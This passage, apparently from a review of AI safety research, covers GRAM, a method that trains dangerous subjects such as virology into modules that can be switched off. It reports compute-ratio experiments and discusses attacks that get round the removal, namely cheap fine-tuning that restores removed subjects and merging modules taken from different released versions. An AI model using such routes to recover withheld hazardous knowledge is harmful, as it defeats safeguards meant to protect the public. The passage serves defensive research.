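where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the list of activations coming in, $E_1$ is the core and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the subject modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if the module is on and 0 if it is off, and $m_1$ is always 1. To give a verified virologist virology and nothing else, the provider sets the virology module's $m$ to 1 and the others to 0.

In some other modular designs, the model learns for itself which module to use for each token. In GRAM the labels on the training text decide:

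| Training text | What is on | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| General | The core and, with probability $p_{\text{cr}}$, one module chosen at random | Everything that is on |
| Virology | The core and the virology module | The virology module every time, and the core and other shared parameters with probability $p_{\text{as}}$ |

The shared parameters include the attention heads and the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent tokens when they enter the model). Virology text therefore sometimes changes these parameters. The virology module is always on when that happens, which makes the shared parameters less likely to learn the subject themselves.

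### The compute ratio

Roland and colleagues score their models by compute ratio, a relative of the compute slowdown. While they train an ordinary model on everything, they record its loss on each subject about 100 times and fit a curve:

$$L(s) = A\,(s + s_0)^{-\alpha}$$

Here $s$ is the training step, and $A$, $s_0$ and $\alpha$ are fitted numbers. To score another model with loss $\ell$ on the subject, they find the step at which the curve reaches $\ell$ and divide it by the step that matches the ordinary model's final loss:

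$$\text{CR} = \frac{L^{-1}(\ell)}{L^{-1}(\ell_{\text{ordinary}})}$$

One of the optional topics in the children's stories was a deadline or time limit. When GRAM had only its module for alien encounters switched on, it scored 0.61 on the deadline stories, meaning it predicted them as well as the ordinary model did 61% of the way through training. A separate model trained without deadline stories scored 0.65. Both models scored 0.99 on stories about aliens.

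A ratio of 0.61 is a slowdown of only 1.6×, far less than Rathi and Radford's 7000×. The slowdown is small because a story about a deadline has much the same grammar and plot as any other children's story, so a model can learn most of what it needs from the other topics. Even leaving out the deadline stories altogether only lowers the ratio to 0.65, so the useful comparison is between GRAM and filtering.

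These ratios are also weak evidence of what a model could help someone do. Roland and colleagues measured only loss, and they acknowledge that it "may not give a complete picture". In the medical experiments described earlier, filters with very different slowdowns produced similar exam scores, so it would be risky to guess from a ratio how well a model could answer a virologist's questions.

### Children's stories

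The stories came from a collection of two million written by a language model, each with one of 48 topics. The team made four topics optional and trained models with 26 million parameters. In one example, a boy called Samuel hears a strange whirring outside before dawn. GRAM continued the story with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on, and with Samuel seeing tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

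They compared GRAM with three alternatives to separate filtering. One is the set of retrained copies described above. Another uses low-rank adapters. The developer freezes a model trained only on the core text, then learns a small correction for each subject:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$W$ is one of the frozen model's weight matrices, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than $W$. The provider can add or leave out each correction, so one copy of the large model can serve everyone. The last alternative, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that trains a finished model to give all tokens probabilities as close to equal as possible when the input is forget-set text.

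The table gives average compute ratios. For the last column, the team fine-tuned each model for 75 steps on 128 short sequences from each removed topic.

| Method | Core stories | Optional topics kept | Topics removed | Removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate filtered models | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Low-rank adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
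| Retrained copies | 0.87 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM matches filtering in every column, within the margin of error. The adapters seem to remove topics best, but they are worse at ordinary stories. Dividing the removed score by the core score roughly corrects for this, and gives 0.81 for filtering and 0.82 for both GRAM and the adapters.

MaxEnt lost nearly all of its effect after the brief fine-tuning attack. GRAM and filtering retained more of theirs, but the attack still roughly halved the gap between kept and removed topics.

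GRAM's results depend heavily on two training settings. When text on an optional topic never changed the shared parameters ($p_{\text{as}} = 0$), removed topics scored 0.69 but kept ones only 0.88. When it always did, kept topics rose to 1.04 and removed ones to 0.89. The other setting, $p_{\text{cr}}$, determines how well the core works with modules on or off. At 0, the core scored 0.98 alone but 0.87 with a module on, because the modules had never been trained on general text. At 1, the core came to depend on a module and fell to 0.79 without one. Values in the middle avoid both problems.

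The team also raised the number of optional topics from 4 to 20, keeping their combined share of the text at 20%. Scores for core stories and kept topics stayed at roughly 0.9. Scores for removed topics stayed between 0.65 and 0.74, rising slightly as the number of topics grew, probably because each module had less text to learn from. Twenty optional topics allow over a million possible profiles, far too many to filter the data separately for each one.

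### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

For a more realistic test, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, computer code and general scientific papers. They added 40 million tokens on each of four optional subjects: virology papers, cybersecurity papers, nuclear physics papers and code in Lisp, a little-used programming language that stood in for a company's private code. They included the general papers so that the modules' scores would reflect their subjects rather than the format of a scientific paper.

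GRAM and the adapters roughly matched separate filtering on the core text, the kept subjects and the removed ones. With its virology module on, GRAM scored about 0.98 on that subject, and the model with an adapter scored about 0.95. MaxEnt did worst, because fine-tuning again reversed most of its effect. GRAM's four modules add about a quarter to the number of parameters, but the model uses only the ones that are switched on when it answers. The team trained GRAM with the same total compute as one ordinary model, whereas filtering needed a separate training run for each of the five profiles they compared (the core alone, and the core with each subject in turn).

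GRAM removes a subject less thoroughly than the filtering studies do. The team took Lisp out of the general code, but they describe no similar step for virology in the web pages. Rathi and Radford used the same collection of web pages, and their classifier flagged 18% of them as medical, a category that includes virology. A GRAM model with its virology module off lacks the research literature, but it has probably still been trained on a fair amount of text about viruses. To remove more, the developer would have to find and label virology in the web pages, which requires the same kind of classifier as ordinary filtering.

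The four subjects also have little in common. Roland and colleagues warn that when a dangerous ability overlaps heavily with a useful one, it may be impossible to separate them cleanly by any method. Modules for human viruses and crop diseases, or for attacking and defending computers, would be a much harder test.

GRAM's clearest advantage over adapters appeared when modules for several subjects were on at once. Its virology score stayed the same when the team switched on all four modules, although it had never trained with more than one on. The model with adapters got worse on every subject when all four were added together. The team doesn't know why GRAM does better, but a separate experiment with 100-million-parameter models suggests that the difference comes from how the modules are trained. Modules built as adapters but trained by GRAM's method behaved like GRAM, while extra MLPs trained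 afterwards on a frozen core behaved like adapters.

This result makes it plausible that one run can produce 16 profiles. The team reports results for the core alone, each module alone and all four together, but not for the ten profiles with two or three subjects.

The fine-tuning attack in this test was small. The team used about 0.5 million tokens from each removed subject, or 1.3% of the module's training data, and trained on them up to 200 times. At the price Maiwald and colleagues assumed for computing, all 200 passes would cost less than two dollars. GRAM resisted the attack about as well as filtering did, but Roland and colleagues expect that an attacker with more data could partly restore the removed subject with either method.

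### From 50 million to 5 billion parameters

The team repeated the comparison at seven model sizes, keeping only virology switched on. As the models grew, the ones with a subject removed fell further behind the ordinary model on that subject, while their scores on the core text hardly changed. Roland and colleagues suggest that a small model mostly learns general features of language, which help with every subject, while a large model learns more that is specific to each subject. GRAM and the adapters had results close to those of filtering at every size.

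The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, partly because of the test's design. The attack always used 0.5 million tokens, while the training data grew with the model. Those tokens equaled about a fifth of the training text on each subject for the smallest model and a five-hundredth for the largest.

At 5 billion parameters, GRAM's virology score with the module on was above the trend from smaller sizes. The team traces this to a change in how they put batches together. Large training runs process each batch in pieces and add up the gradients. In the smaller GRAM models, all the pieces in a batch came from one kind of text, which held back learning in the modules. To compensate, the team showed these models text on the optional subjects three or four times as often. At 5 billion parameters, they fixed the problem by mixing different kinds of text within a batch, but kept the extra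 repetition.

A check at 200 million parameters, without the repetition, supports this explanation. Mixing the text raised GRAM's score on kept subjects from 0.75 to 1.11, while the score on removed subjects stayed at about 0.7. So the problem probably affects how well the modules learn more than how well GRAM removes a subject. Still, the team trained only one model of each kind at the two largest sizes, and they guessed the value GRAM should have reached on virology at 5 billion parameters.

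### When half the labels are missing

In all of these tests, the developer knows the subject of every training document. In another experiment, with models of 400 million parameters, Roland and colleagues discarded half of the labels. Filtering and adapters had to treat unlabelled text as core text, so they also trained the core on the unlabelled half of the optional subjects' text. For unlabelled text, GRAM switched on the core and all the modules and let training update them all.

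With all four subjects removed, GRAM's average score on them was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both filtering and adapters. GRAM scored 0.96 on the core text, slightly below filtering's 0.99. GRAM's lower score on the removed subjects is the strongest argument for modules over filtering, because a developer who has to label hundreds of billions of tokens will miss some.

The likely explanation is an effect called absorption. Once labelled papers have made the virology module good at virology, an unlabelled virology paper mostly changes that module, even though nothing confines the updates there. Shilov and colleagues saw the same effect when they tried to remove Spanish from a model trained on stories in English and Spanish. Even without masking, Spanish text updated the reserved parameters much more strongly than English text did. In one run, they trained the model on 144 million tokens of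 unlabelled Spanish. After they deleted the reserved parameters, it performed about as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of Spanish, less than 1% as many. This leakage got smaller as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. With filtering, a model would learn from all the Spanish text that the filter missed.

Both experiments hid labels at random, though, whereas real classifiers make most of their mistakes on unusual or indirect text. A module may be less likely to absorb a passage that doesn't look much like the labelled ones. The Wikipedia test is reassuring because its labels came from a real classifier, and SGTM still did better than either filter. Another limitation is that Spanish is easy to isolate, since it shares few words with English.

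For the half-labelled test, Roland and colleagues had to shrink the modules to an eighth of their usual size, and they report results only with all the modules turned off. So it isn't clear whether modules this small would still give a trusted virologist a good model.

### What the switches control

With modules, a hosted service doesn't have to choose between running 16 models and relying on a classifier to keep each verified user to their own subject. A virologist would use a version with the cybersecurity module turned off, so a clever prompt couldn't retrieve what that module holds. The service would still have to verify accounts correctly, and anyone who stole the full set of weights would get every module.

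The provider can also turn a module partly on by setting its $m$ between 0 and 1. Roland and colleagues found that the score on the subject rises smoothly with $m$, while the score on core text stays the same. But this probably wouldn't produce safe partial answers. A module at half strength makes the model worse at predicting text on the whole subject, and there is no reason to expect the model to lose the dangerous details first.

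With open weights, the developer would delete modules before publishing the model. This should work if everyone gets the same version. Publishing several versions with different modules is riskier, because they would all share a core. Someone could download a version with virology and another with cybersecurity, then copy both modules into one model. GRAM's ability to combine subjects would make this easier. Separately trained models would be much harder to merge this way.

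The switches determine which subjects a user has available, but nobody has shown that they let a model respond differently to each subject that is off. If virology and cybersecurity are both off, the model still has to identify which of the two a question is about before it can give the right referral. Roland and colleagues didn't test whether it can. It might do better than a token-filtered model, because text on the optional subjects sometimes changes the shared parameters, which could help the model distinguish the subjects. This is only a guess, but it could be tested with little compute by fitting a probe to the core's activations with all the modules off.

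Refusals are also untested, because all the GRAM models were plain text predictors. Roland and colleagues say that later training, such as teaching the model to follow instructions, could either strengthen or weaken the separation. Refusal training would be particularly difficult because every profile uses the same core. If the developer trains the model to refuse virology questions with the virology module off, the core might learn to refuse them even when the module is on, and the model would turn away the verified virologist too. The developer could train on the same questions in both settings, with refusals when the module is off and answers when it is on. The model would then have to learn to use the module's contribution as the signal to answer, and to do so separately for each subject in a profile with two subjects on and two off.
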